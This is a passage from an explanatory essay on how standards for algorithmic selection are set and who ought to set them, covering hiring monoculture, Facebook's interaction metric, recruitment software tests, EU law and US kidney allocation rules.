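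Many of them might have approved. Milli and colleagues cite a survey in which American adults thought social media platforms amplify hostile and divisive content but shouldn't. But people can want fewer insults in their feeds without wanting a ranker to change how they feel about a political party. Those feelings may also be justified. If a party started jailing journalists, a ranker that made people warm to it would still count as a success on the polarisation index.

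Stray and colleagues say they want to make conflict constructive, not eliminate it. They say hostility between parties can weaken democracy and lead to violence, but acknowledge that other scholars find little evidence for that link. In their own experiment, hostility fell slightly while support for violence didn't measurably change. The fall may have been too small to affect support for violence, so the link is still possible, but the main reason for choosing this standard remains unconfirmed.

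*Add News* had the largest estimated fall in polarisation, which made it the best by the researchers' standard, but it did worst in users' own reports of their experience. A platform's own ranking is no more neutral than the researchers', because users didn't choose engagement as its objective either. Polarisation also affects people who never open the app, so users' wishes can't be the only consideration.

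Members of the team are now building feeds that people on Bluesky, a smaller social network, could choose. That would avoid imposing the goal on anyone, but the people most hostile to the other party may be the least likely to sign up.

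## When many institutions use the same selector

People who dislike X's ranking can try a Bluesky feed that ranks posts differently. A job applicant rejected by one employer's software can also apply elsewhere, but the next employer may use the same software. *Algorithmic monoculture* means that many institutions use the same or very similar selection systems. The name comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole region's harvest if every field grows the same crop. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) reports that over 60 percent of the Fortune 100, a list of the largest US companies, use the same screening service, partly because few organisations can afford to build their own.

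Each employer may have good reasons for its choice of software. But when many employers choose the same software, they may make worse hires overall or keep rejecting the same applicants.

### How a more accurate algorithm can make hiring worse

Iris, Jon and Kai apply to two firms, each with one job. Iris would bring either firm a profit of $100,000, Jon $10,000 and Kai nothing, but the firms don't know this. Each firm can ask its own recruiter to rank the three or buy a ranking from a software vendor. A ranking is either right (Iris, Jon, Kai) or wrongly puts Iris last (Jon, Kai, Iris). Each recruiter makes this mistake 20 percent of the time, independently of the other, and the vendor's algorithm makes it 10 percent of the time. A coin toss decides which firm hires first, and the other firm then hires the highest-ranked person left on its list.

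If both firms use recruiters, Iris goes without a job only when both recruiters overlook her, which happens 4 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.2). If both firms buy the algorithm, they get the same list, so she goes without a job whenever the algorithm overlooks her, which happens 10 percent of the time. Jon gets a job either way. The firms' combined profit therefore averages $106,000 with recruiters and $100,000 with the algorithm, although the algorithm makes half as many mistakes as a recruiter.

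The table gives one firm's average profit, in thousands of dollars.

| This firm uses | Other firm uses a recruiter | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| A recruiter | 53.0 | 49.5 |
| The algorithm | 58.5 | 50.0 |

Whatever the other firm does, each firm earns more with the algorithm. Both therefore buy it, and each makes $50,000 instead of $53,000.

The example is a simple case of the model in Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). They prove that, however accurate the recruiters are, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms would choose even though they would do better if both kept their recruiters. The proof assumes that the firm hiring second does better if its rival uses a less accurate ranking. It also assumes that when two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the first person on either list is better on average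 than the second.

Kleinberg and Raghavan explain the second of these conditions with a committee that has two posts to fill. After hiring its first choice, the committee could take the runner-up or meet the next day and rank the remaining candidates again. If the condition holds, the new ranking is better on average. Two firms with separate recruiters get this second ranking automatically.

The loss from sharing an algorithm may be small. It is about 4 percent in one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's cases, with three candidates. In another, with three firms, each firm's expected value falls only from 0.552 to 0.551. Under one standard model of ranking errors, sharing makes no difference, and under some others it can help. In the example, an algorithm that overlooked Iris less than 4 percent of the time would leave both firms better off. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves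 a limit on the loss in a related model and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare. But Kleinberg and Raghavan show that sharing can turn an overall gain into a loss if a bad hire can cost a firm more than he brings in.

A shared algorithm could also draw on several opinions. If the vendor combined its own ranking with both recruiters' and put Iris first whenever any of the three had spotted her, it would overlook her only 0.4 percent of the time. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that such a combination can do at least as well as many separate algorithms, but they say it is unclear whether anyone could build one in practice.

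### When an arbitrary rule is everywhere

Suppose the algorithm overlooks Iris because she once worked abroad, and the few past employees who had done so happened to do badly. The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the law professor Deborah Hellman would call this rule arbitrary, by which they mean that it is badly suited to the employer's own aims. They use the name "algorithmic leviathans" for systems that apply such rules across a whole sector. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

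1. An employer that rejects an applicant under an arbitrary rule doesn't wrong her merely because the rule is arbitrary.
2. If many employers use the same rule, it shuts the same people out of a whole field of opportunity.
3. Shutting somebody out of an important field, such as employment or credit, requires a justification.
4. An arbitrary rule has no such justification, because it doesn't even serve the employers who use it.

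Employers can therefore do wrong together by using a rule that any one of them could have used alone without wronging anybody.

There is a good case for the first premise, although it sounds odd. An employer who interviews only people born on a Tuesday is foolish and will probably lose money, but applicants born on other days are not entitled to have him run his business well. Creel and Hellman accept that he would wrong applicants if he rejected them for their race, or if he advertised one criterion and applied another, but the complaint would then be about discrimination or a broken promise.

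Anyone who thinks the best candidate has a claim to the job will reject this premise. It is also much less plausible for public bodies. A benefits office holds money for people who meet the legal conditions, so it wrongs an eligible claimant if it turns her away for being born on a Wednesday, even if every other office would have paid her.

Hedden and Raghavan dispute the second premise by counting jobs. If two firms with one job each choose from three applicants, they will hire two of them whether or not the firms share a ranking. If nothing is known about the rankings, each applicant has a one in three chance of being left without a job either way. An applicant rejected by the first firm can still be hired by the second, even if they share a ranking, because the first has already taken its favourite.

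They also argue that if every available algorithm put one group or another last, a single shared algorithm would be certain to exclude a group, while a mixture might not. But separate algorithms can leave a whole group without jobs even if none of them puts it last, because a person whom every firm ranks second may never get an offer.

Hedden and Raghavan agree that separate algorithms would accept more people if each firm hired everyone above a fixed score, but they object that this assumes extra jobs. Their objection is weaker for loans, because a bank with money to spare can make extra loans. A shared credit model may therefore increase the number of people who can't borrow from anyone.

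Even when the number of jobs is fixed, it matters whether the same people keep losing. Suppose ten people compete every year for nine one-year jobs, and this goes on for ten years. If all the employers use one ranking that never changes, the same person will be out of work the whole time. If the rankings vary at random from year to year, each person will be out of work for one year on average. Both cases add up to ten years of unemployment, but it is probably much worse for one person to bear all ten, because savings run out and employers are wary of long gaps.

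So Creel and Hellman's second premise is more convincing as a claim about how long and how completely the same people lose out than about how many do. *Algorithmic Pluralism* similarly describes monoculture as a severe bottleneck, a narrow point that people must pass through to reach many opportunities. The only employer in a remote town could be a bottleneck too. Buying from different vendors may not remove the bottleneck. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) hypothesizes that systems with shared components will fail the same people more often.

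### Four million applications and one vendor

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, tested these worries on the records of pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants with online games. The records run from December 2018 to December 2022 and cover about 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers.

The games are supposed to measure traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. To build a model for an employer, pymetrics took the game results of at least 50 people who already did the job and trained the model to tell them apart from random people in its database. Pymetrics recommended applicants who scored above 0.5, which was on average 58 percent of the applicants for a position. The researchers treat the rest as rejected, because an employer with thousands of applications was unlikely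 to consider them further.

Under US guidelines, a selection has an *adverse impact* on a group if the group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the most successful group's and the difference is statistically significant. Black applicants sent 25.87 percent of their applications to positions with an adverse impact on Black applicants. For Asian applicants, the equivalent figure was 14.74 percent. If both groups' applications to those positions had been recommended at the most successful group's rate, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have passed.

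An earlier audit by pymetrics's own researchers found no disparity large enough to prompt scrutiny, because it pooled all the positions. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* illustrates the problem with a hypothetical example. Suppose 100 white and 100 Black people apply for warehouse jobs, and the same numbers apply for finance jobs. The software recommends 50 white and 70 Black applicants for the warehouse, and 70 white and 50 Black applicants for finance. When the jobs are pooled, it recommends 60 percent of each group. But in finance, the rate for Black applicants is only 71 percent of the rate for white applicants, which is below the four-fifths threshold.

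In the real data, pooling mostly diluted the disparities instead of cancelling them out. Overall, the models recommended 52.5 percent of applications from Black applicants and 58.3 percent of those from white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the test. Only about 11 percent of the positions tested had an adverse impact on Black applicants, and the others raised the average. The true share may be higher, since about 60 percent of applicants didn't give their race. An adverse impact is grounds for an investigation, but it doesn't prove that an employer broke the law.

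An employer using pymetrics could have had these disparities even if no other firm used it. The evidence about monoculture comes instead from people who applied more than once. Of those who applied to four positions, 10 percent got no recommendation, and of those who applied to ten, 4 percent got none. If each position had independently rejected 41.8 percent of its applicants, the average rate, these figures would have been about 3 percent and 0.02 percent. These estimates are rough because rejection rates differ by position, but Bommasani and colleagues used each position's own rate and also found far more people rejected everywhere than independent decisions would produce.

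The figure for ten applications rests on few cases, about 21 (4 percent) of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions. When the researchers had 495 models score 939 applicants, every applicant was recommended by at least 52 models. But in a simulation where people applied to a realistic range of positions, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1 percent, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

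### What the hiring data can't show

The repeated rejections are hard to interpret because the data don't include how well anyone would have done the job. Suppose half of all applicants are strong and half are weak, and that each employer, using its own separate method, rejects 20 percent of the strong ones and 60 percent of the weak ones. The average rejection rate is 40 percent, so a calculation that ignored quality would predict that 2.6 percent of people who applied to four employers would be rejected by all four. The true figure would be 6.6 percent, because weak applicants are rejected so often. Some of the repeated rejections at pymetrics may likewise have happened because the applicants were wrong for all those jobs.

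Bommasani and colleagues compare their results with an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, the number of applicants rejected everywhere was close to what independent decisions would produce. But the researchers had designed the applications to be equally appealing, which removed most of the differences in quality that make real employers agree, so the comparison can't establish that sharing a vendor caused the difference in results. In *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*, Smith (2026) quotes Bana as saying that the study contains no causal evidence.

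The study also covers only one vendor, whose method is unusual, and doesn't record whom the employers hired. Hedden and Raghavan argue that getting past the first screen is often worth little to an applicant who doesn't get the job. Someone with three recommendations but no offer is still looking for work, just like someone with no recommendations.

### Adding chance

Employers could make rejections less uniform by using a lottery for candidates whose scores are close. How much this lowers the average ability of those hired depends on how many people enter the draw. The table uses the earlier example of an employer whose test has a correlation of 0.5 with ability and who hires 10 percent of a large pool. Ability is in standard deviations above the average applicant.

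| Method | Mean ability of those hired |
|---|---|
| Take the top 10% | 0.88 |
| Take the top 8%, then fill the other places by lottery from the next 4% | 0.87 |
| Fill all the places by lottery from the top 20% | 0.70 |
| Fill all the places by lottery from everyone | 0 |

The small lottery makes selection barely less accurate, because the test can hardly distinguish the people in it. But it helps only people near the threshold. When the algorithm overlooks Iris, it ranks her last, so she would never enter the draw.

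Creel and Hellman prefer to randomise the rule itself. Developers can often train several models that are about equally accurate but make mistakes about different people. Suppose three such models each wrongly reject one good applicant. The first rejects Lena, the second Omar and the third Pia. If five employers use the first model, all five reject Lena. If each employer instead draws one of the three models at random for each applicant, the expected number of wrong rejections is still five, but the chance that all five employers reject Lena is 1 in 243. This works only if the employers draw separately, because if the vendor drew one model for everybody, one of the three applicants would still be rejected everywhere.

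Randomising the rule can even improve hiring overall. If Iris's two firms used different models that each independently overlooked her 10 percent of the time, both would overlook her only 1 percent of the time. Their combined profit would average $109,000 instead of $100,000. Real models trained on similar data would probably share many mistakes, so the gain would be smaller. And if all the models rated Black applicants too low for finance jobs, choosing among them at random wouldn't help those applicants.

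The fairness argument for chance doesn't depend on such gains. Hedden and Raghavan describe a later version of Creel's view based on *contractualism*, the theory that an arrangement is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject it. Lena could reasonably reject a system that fails her everywhere if a cheap alternative would reduce this kind of exclusion rather than just move it to somebody else. Omar and Pia would face some extra rejections under the alternative, but neither would be likely to fail everywhere, so their complaints are weaker than hers.

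A lottery can't reduce the number of people without a job when the number of jobs is fixed, so the argument for using one in hiring depends on sparing people repeated rejection. The argument also weakens the more a lottery reduces accuracy. A hospital that chose its surgeons by lot from the top 20 percent of applicants, instead of taking the top 10 percent, would spread the chances more widely, but its patients would be worse off.

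Employers can also use chance to find out whom the software wrongly rejects. In Smith's interview, Bana advises them to regularly let a random group of applicants past the first stage and see how they fare. An employer that hired some of the people its software would have rejected could compare their work with that of its other new staff. The comparison would provide evidence, missing from the pymetrics records, about the quality of rejected applicants.

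## Who sets the standard in practice

When pymetrics built a hiring model, it based the standard partly on the employer's existing staff and partly on its own choice of games and pass mark, so nobody had to write down what a good employee was. Outsiders seldom see how such standards come about, but a researcher who took a job on a data science team has described one case in detail.

### How a car-finance company defined a good lead

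Passi and Barocas describe a project at CarCorp, an American company, in *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (2019). One of them worked as a data scientist for CarCorp's parent company for six months in 2017 and interviewed the people involved. The paper uses pseudonyms throughout.

CarCorp collects the details of people who want to buy a car on credit but have low credit scores, between 300 and 600, or little credit history. It sells these details, called leads, to car dealers. Brian, a project manager, wanted to use data science to "improve the quality" of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

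Staff disagreed about what made a sales lead good. Some thought it depended on the person's salary, others on whether the dealer had the right car in stock. But everyone on the business team agreed that a good lead brought the dealer business. Ron, a business analyst, said they had narrowed the question to how likely a person was to buy or finance a car once CarCorp had sent them to a dealer, so a good lead came to mean someone who could get finance.

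Dealers had different rules for approving finance, so someone rejected by one dealer might be approved by another. The business and data science teams therefore planned to match each person with the dealer most likely to approve them. That required records of whom each dealer had approved. CarCorp had processed almost two million leads in 2017 alone, but few dealers told it what happened to those leads, because they had little to gain by reporting back. The data scientists said they couldn't do the matching without more of these records, and told the business team to invest in collecting them.

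Meanwhile, the two teams looked for a substitute in the existing files for dealers' decisions. Credit scores were an obvious choice because dealers rely on them. CarCorp couldn't get exact scores from credit bureaus because US law requires the person's consent, and people had no reason to give that consent to a company that doesn't lend. But it had approximate scores for about 10 percent of its leads, and these had improved its predictions of who would get financing. The business team asked whether machine learning could estimate scores for the other 90 percent.

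Suppliers gave the approximate credit scores in overlapping ranges. One might use 476 to 525, and another 451 to 500. While a data scientist called Alex was trying to reconcile them, the business analysts suggested using only two groups, above 500 and below, because market research and word of mouth indicated that people with scores above 500 were much more likely to get finance. A good lead then came to mean somebody with a credit score above 500.

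The shortcut didn't solve the problem, because many people scored between 476 and 525, on either side of the line. Alex's best models did only slightly better than a coin toss at telling who was above the line and who was below it. Free tax data for each postal area didn't help. The credit bureau Experian sold more detailed data, but Alex couldn't tell whether it would be useful without buying it, and the online description didn't convince him. The team didn't buy it, and two months later the company halted the project.

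Alex blamed the data, but Ron thought the problem was the task. He reasoned that people with good credit tend to have it for the same reason, while there are "a thousand reasons" for bad credit and CarCorp had no record of most of them. By then, he was explaining why it is hard to tell a score of 490 from one of 510, a distinction nobody had wanted to make when the project began.

No single person at CarCorp decided that a score of 500 was what mattered. Brian wanted to keep customers, the business team wanted a definition its members could agree on, and Alex wanted categories that didn't overlap. The law on credit data also affected the result, as did the dealers, who kept their records to themselves. The people looking for a loan had no part in the decision.

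The choice of definition would have affected which applicants were sent to a dealer. Suppose Rosa has a score of 480, and one dealer often lends to people like her. The original plan would have matched her with that dealer, but the later 500 rule would not have sent her to any dealer. Sam has a score of 520, but dealers have usually rejected people from his part of town. A model trained on dealers' decisions might never have sent him to a dealer, but the 500 rule would have. Passi and Barocas conclude that neither definition is clearly fairer, and report that the team never explicitly discussed the ethics of its system.

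This was one project, and it never produced a working system. Passi and Barocas say they saw similar dynamics in several other projects at the parent company, but they don't estimate how common these dynamics are elsewhere.

Technology can also suggest an objective that people might not otherwise have pursued. Passi and Barocas give the example of American universities that predict how large a discount would persuade each applicant to enrol. Instead of spending $20,000 on full tuition for one poor student, a university could offer $5,000 each to four rich students, who would pay the remaining $15,000 a year and bring in $240,000 over four years. Some writers blame the university's goal and others the technology that made the scheme attractive, but Passi and Barocas think both explanations leave out the staff who have to decide what a good student is and how to balance quality against cost.

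An organisation with no recorded outcomes may pay annotators to label examples, and the annotators have to make similar decisions. The assessors who disagreed about the Paris airport query each had to decide how much a partial answer was worth. A search engine trained on their grades would reflect those decisions, even if whoever wrote their instructions had never considered partial answers.

### Facebook's points for meaningful interactions

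In January 2018, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that product managers should aim to help people interact with friends and family rather than find relevant content. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, report that he justified the change with research suggesting that passively watching videos was worse for people's well-being. A less publicised reason, according to internal documents, was that comments, likes and reshares had fallen during 2017, and the company feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook.

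Facebook then had to turn "meaningful social interactions" into a number. It produced the first version in just over a month, according to Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, which draws on documents disclosed by Frances Haugen, a former employee. A like earned 1 point, a reaction emoji or a reshare without text earned 5, and a "significant" comment, which could have as few as five different words, earned 30. Facebook then adjusted the total for how close the people were, multiplying it by 0.5 if they only belonged to the same group and by 0.3 if they were strangers.

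Suppose 60 friends like a baby photo, which earns 60 points. A political post gets 2 likes, 4 angry emojis and 3 short, hostile comments, which earn 2 + 20 + 90 = 112 points. If interactions between friends count in full and all these people are friends, the political post outscores the photo. If the people quarrelling are strangers, their post earns only about 34 points, and the photo scores higher.

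To choose the weights, Facebook surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. It also used experiments in which some posts got extra likes or comments, to predict how many more posts people would write as a result. The company was worried about how much people posted, and what encourages them to post isn't necessarily what they find meaningful. Facebook (2021) later wrote that it weights predicted actions according to what people say in surveys is meaningful and worth their time, but in 2018, at least, it didn't rely on surveys alone.

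The new metric slowed the fall in comments, and the number of daily users mostly improved. But many users told Facebook in the summer of 2018 that their feeds had got worse, and its data scientists concluded that the weight on reshares was making angry voices louder. One Polish political party estimated that the change had shifted its posts from 50 to 80 percent negative.

Facebook also relied less on the metric where it drove users away. Metz reports that in April 2018, staff found it was reducing the number of people in India who used the Android app each day. By the end of September, Facebook was combining the metric with more video in 11 countries. Adding video is hard to reconcile with the public explanation that less passive viewing would be better for people.

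In 2020, Facebook staff proposed removing a boost for posts likely to be reshared through long chains of users. The company had already done this for civic and health information, and early tests there had reduced the spread of false content. According to an internal memo quoted by Hagey and Horwitz, Zuckerberg was open to testing a wider change but wouldn't launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Facebook had introduced this metric, which it abbreviated as MSI, two years earlier to make its feed healthier, but a proposal to reduce harm could now fail because it lowered the score.

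Public relations helped decide how much weight Facebook gave the angry emoji. The emoji started at 5 points, like the other reactions, and Facebook later cut it to 1.5. In September 2020, staff announced that it would fall to zero. Metz quotes an internal proposal from that July, in which staff said they had consulted "Comms", presumably the communications department, about whether 0 or 0.5 was "more externally defendable".

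The documents are a selection disclosed by a critic of the company. A Facebook spokeswoman told Metz that significant research led to the metric and that the company tested it three times before launch. Neither point conflicts with the documents' account of how staff arrived at the weights.

### When the standard comes with the software

An employer that buys recruitment software may use a standard that nobody in the company chose. *Humanless Resources?* (2026), by the privacy campaign group Privacy International, describes tests of two such products, Talenteria and Manatal. In January and February 2026, the group's researchers signed up for free trials as an employer. They posted ten identical adverts for a legal officer and ten for a technologist (Privacy International, *Technical Annex*, 2026). A member of staff applied to all ten adverts for each job with the same CV. At first, the researchers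 pasted in the job description and left the other settings unchanged.

| Repeated application | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Talenteria, legal officer's CV | 5.5 out of 10 | 7.23 out of 10 |
| Talenteria, technologist's CV | 1.9 out of 10 | 3.3 out of 10 |
| Talenteria, legal officer's video interview | 4.9 out of 10 | 6.0 out of 10 |
| Manatal, technologist's CV written by ChatGPT | 55% | 78% |

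The interview scores are weaker evidence than the others because the candidates repeated the same scripted answers but the software asked different follow-up questions and sometimes malfunctioned.

Two of the ten identical legal officer applications would have failed with a pass mark of 6. When the researchers set that pass mark in a second round, the software didn't apply it consistently. It rejected two technologists who scored 2.83 but not others with the same score. Creel and Hellman recommend deliberately adding chance to selection, but an employer using this software would have been selecting partly by chance without knowing it.

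Both products also preferred CVs that ChatGPT had written from the job advert. One scored higher than the human version even though it had an unfilled placeholder in place of the applicant's degree. In its reply, Talenteria (2026) denied favouring AI-written CVs but accepted that a CV closely tailored to an advert may look like a better match because it repeats more of the advert's terms. An employer could therefore reward applicants for repeating its advert without having decided to.

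When Privacy International ran its tests, Talenteria assessed applicants on broad default criteria, such as skills and education, unless the employer changed them. The company says its software now extracts more specific criteria from the job description. OpenAI's models help score candidates against them. The standard may therefore depend on how a manager worded an advert, which criteria Talenteria's software extracted from it and how another company's model scored the CVs.

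Talenteria says that employers "remain responsible" for their decisions, and it now lets recruiters override the score. But Privacy International found that neither Talenteria nor Manatal explained how it turned a CV into a number. When the researchers set Manatal to require one of the six official UN languages, a candidate's score rose from 60 to 70 percent, although the CV listed no language qualifications. English was one of the six, so a rise may have been reasonable, but a recruiter couldn't tell why the score rose by ten points.

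These were small tests of two products, using two people's work histories. Talenteria has since changed its models and scoring, and releases a new version about once a month. Manatal didn't respond to the findings. Frequent updates may fix some faults, but Privacy International points out that they could also mean two people who apply for the same job a few weeks apart face different standards.

Applicants may struggle to find out who is responsible. Simmons & Simmons' *AI in recruitment* describes an investigation by the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator. In several cases, the vendor and the recruiter each referred applicants to the other's privacy notice, but neither notice contained the information.

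### What the law decides

Some laws regulate the procedure for selecting people or posts, for example by requiring an organisation to publish its criteria. Others restrict the standard itself by limiting what can count for or against a candidate. Most of the recent European rules on automated selection concern procedure.

Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, including the most important criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. If Facebook used its 2018 points today, it would have to tell European users that comments counted for much more than likes, though it might not have to give the ratio of 30 to 1. Article 38 requires the largest platforms and search engines to offer at least one option that isn't based on profiling the user, but the operator can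 still decide what its default ranking rewards.

Articles 34 and 35 of the same law come closer to regulating the standard. They require the largest services to assess and reduce serious risks to society, including harm to civic discourse, and mention changes to recommender systems as one way to reduce them. A regulator could therefore object to a ranking because of what it promotes, even if the platform had described the ranking accurately.

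Under the EU's AI Act, many systems that select people count as high-risk, including those for admitting students, filtering job applications and deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits. Their developers will have to manage risks, check the quality of training data, make human oversight possible and document what the system is designed to optimise for. If CarCorp's system were subject to these duties, somebody would have to write down the 500 rule and the reasons for it. That might prompt an argument about the rule, but it wouldn't ensure that the rule was a good one.

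These duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law postponed high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028. The earlier date covers selection in education, work and benefits. The Act's ban on certain kinds of social scoring has applied since February 2025, and it does restrict the standard. For example, an authority can't use a score based on people's social behaviour to treat them badly in an unrelated context.

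Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, limits decisions made solely by automated means if they have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation can make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Where it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention and contest the result. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the SCHUFA case that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it, so the rule may also apply to companies that only sell scores.

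The UK has relaxed its version through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which allows more automated decisions if the organisation provides safeguards. Under either version, it matters whether a person really reviews the result. The ICO found a tension between saving time and keeping meaningful human involvement in each decision, especially when employers rejected applicants. A careful reviewer could catch a misread CV, but if she applied the employer's criteria faithfully, she would reproduce any fault in them.

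Discrimination law restricts the standard more directly. O’Sullivan (2026), in *How Algorithmic Systems Automate Inequality*, explains that European law covers indirect discrimination, where an apparently neutral rule disadvantages a protected group, whatever the employer intended. The employer may still be able to justify the rule. The recruitment software company PageUp, in its *AI Transparency Statement*, summarises Californian regulations that took effect in October 2025. They prohibit selection criteria, including proxies, that discriminate based on a protected characteristic.

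The small firm with two sales jobs might therefore have to stop ranking applicants by distance from the office, if the ranking disadvantaged an ethnic group and the firm couldn't justify it. But the law would still leave the firm to choose whether to hire for sales or for length of stay.

Discrimination law also leaves out some objectionable standards. A Dutch system for detecting childcare benefit fraud treated dual nationality and low income as warning signs, and the authorities wrongly accused tens of thousands of families. Many discrimination laws cover nationality and ethnic origin but not poverty. O'Sullivan argues that flagging poor families at the same rate in every racial group would still be wrong if the authorities shouldn't be subjecting the poor to mass surveillance at all.

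The American case Mobley v. Workday may help settle how far vendors are responsible for the standards in their software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, sued Workday in 2023 after more than a hundred unsuccessful applications to employers that used its software. He alleges that Workday's screening tools discriminated against him because of his race, age and disability. Workday denies this. In July 2024, a federal judge in California allowed much of the case to continue on the theory that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers. In May 2025, she gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim.

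The case was still going on when O'Sullivan wrote about it in January 2026, and neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates. If the agency theory succeeds, a vendor won't be able to avoid liability by saying that employers make the final decision. Employers could be liable too, even if they never knew which criteria the software used.

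## Who ought to set the standard

A court may rule that Workday is liable for its screening tools, but that would not settle who ought to choose the criteria. The philosopher Seth Lazar says that justifying power involves three questions: what somebody uses it for, how they use it, and whether they are the right person to hold it. The hospital porter who reordered the waiting list exactly by medical need had a good purpose but could not justify being the one to decide. As Wang and colleagues summarise Lazar's view, organisations use many machine-learning systems to govern people, so they have to meet standards of legitimacy, which include publicly explaining their use of that power.

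### The operator and the user

A woman who runs a website about railways can put steam engines at the top of every page. She pays for the site, nobody has to read it, and a reader who prefers trams can start another. If site owners had to justify their rankings to a committee, there would probably be fewer websites, and they would be more alike. A similar argument applies to the owner of a small firm who is filling two sales jobs. He loses money if he hires badly, so he has a reason to choose carefully and a claim to decide which risks to take.

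This argument is strong as long as people can go elsewhere. A defendant can't choose another court, and a rejected applicant may find that the next employer uses the same vendor. Wang and colleagues accept that private firms have more latitude than governments, but argue that a company making highly consequential decisions about people takes on some of a government's power. They would demand more justification when people have little choice, when the consequences are severe, and when the system distributes burdens rather than opportunities. By those tests, a credit-scoring company that every bank relies on would have to justify its predictions, while a travel agency could predict who wants a holiday without explaining itself.

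For feeds and search engines, another answer is to let each user choose. Nora knows more about her life than the platform does, and much of the harm from a bad feed falls on her. Sliders for weighting different values show that such controls are possible. But Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, point out that controls that do nothing can make users more satisfied, and that users may not notice real controls even when their effects are large. Users can also choose things that harm them. Should a platform keep showing dieting videos to somebody who asks for them but seems to have an eating disorder?

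User choice does not help in selecting people, because the candidates are rivals. If the school let its four pupils choose the standard for awarding the tutor, Ana would choose need, Ben merit, Cara risk and Dev benefit, and each would win by their own standard.

### Doctors and the Seattle committee

Experts can see consequences that other people miss. The error in the UK's liver formulas, which kept cancer patients from getting offers, was hard even for statisticians to spot, and a public meeting would have been unlikely to find it. An expert can also tell a committee that a standard it likes is impossible to measure.

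But people can know a standard's consequences without knowing which ones matter most. Belding Scribner, a doctor in Seattle, faced this problem in 1960 after he used Teflon tubing to make long-term dialysis possible. Dialysis cleans the blood of people whose kidneys have failed. Scribner had four machines for a huge number of dying patients. Russell Sage Foundation's *RSF Author David G. Robinson Discusses His New Book*, an interview with a researcher who studies how people govern software, describes Scribner's solution. Doctors decided which patients were medically suitable, and a committee of local people, including a minister, a housewife and a banker, chose among them. Scribner thought doctors were experts on medicine but not the only experts on ethics.

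The committee had no clear rules, and reports suggested that it favoured men with jobs and families. It closed after a public outcry. The episode therefore also counts against handing the choice to lay people without safeguards.

In a talk for Data & Society, Robinson gives an example of a value judgment that looked like a medical one. After a new drug made transplants between strangers practical in the early 1980s, the rules for allocating kidneys gave a lot of weight to matching certain proteins in the donor and the patient. These proteins were partly correlated with race. Kidney failure was about three times as common among Black Americans as among white Americans, but the donors resembled the general population, so the matching rule tended to favour white patients. The evidence that a partial match made a transplant last longer was unclear. Robinson thinks doctors were tempted to give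 matching more importance than it deserved because it spared them from explicitly choosing who should come first. Many of the doctors who later got its weight reduced were African American, which suggests that it matters which experts help set the rules.

### How the United States rewrote its kidney rule

Robinson's book *Voices in the Code* (2022) describes how patients, doctors and officials spent ten years arguing about how to allocate donated kidneys. About 100,000 people are on the US transplant list at any time, most waiting for a kidney, according to ABC News' *How the US organ transplant system works and what to ask* (2026). A 1984 law requires a national computer system to match organs to patients by "established medical criteria", but many patients could benefit from the same kidney, so medical criteria alone can't determine who gets it. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation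 Network (OPTN) makes the allocation rules, and its bylaws reserve at least a quarter of the board's seats for transplant patients, donors and their families.

By 2003, older patients were often getting kidneys that could have lasted for decades, while younger ones got kidneys that would soon need replacing. The first reform proposal was to maximise life years from transplant, or LYFT. The computer would offer each kidney to the patient whose life it would extend the most.

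At a public meeting in Dallas in February 2007, a 54-year-old traffic engineer called Clive Grawe objected to the proposal. He had an inherited disease that slowly destroys the kidneys, and he had looked after himself. If one patient with this disease neglects his health and needs a transplant at 40, while another is careful and needs one at 55, LYFT would tend to put the careless patient first. Wang and colleagues say the proposal failed partly because it gave patients an incentive to let their kidneys fail early.

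An independent group of analysts also simulated the effects of LYFT and found that the share of kidneys going to people in their twenties would have tripled, while the share going to people over 50 would have roughly halved. Once everyone could see these figures, the committees rejected LYFT. A rule that maximised years of life would also have counted against people whose health was worse because they had lacked medical care.

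The next proposal, known as 20/80, would have given the best 20 percent of kidneys to the patients likely to live longest with them. It would have matched the rest by age, with donor and recipient no more than 15 years apart. Stanford HAI's *Evolution of an Algorithm* (2020) reports that the government thought this would break the law against age discrimination. Such plans were abandoned, though supporters of one version estimated that it would give recipients about 15,000 more years of life annually.

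The rule that took effect in December 2014 was a compromise. It still directs the best kidneys to the patients with the longest expected survival, but it offers the other kidneys mostly by waiting time. It also counts that time from the start of dialysis rather than from the date a patient joins the list. Suppose two people start dialysis in the same month, and one joins the list immediately while the other, who has no regular doctor, joins three years later. The old rule put the second patient three years behind, whereas the new rule gives them both the same waiting time. Robinson reports that the gap between racial groups in the monthly chance of a transplant narrowed greatly after the change.

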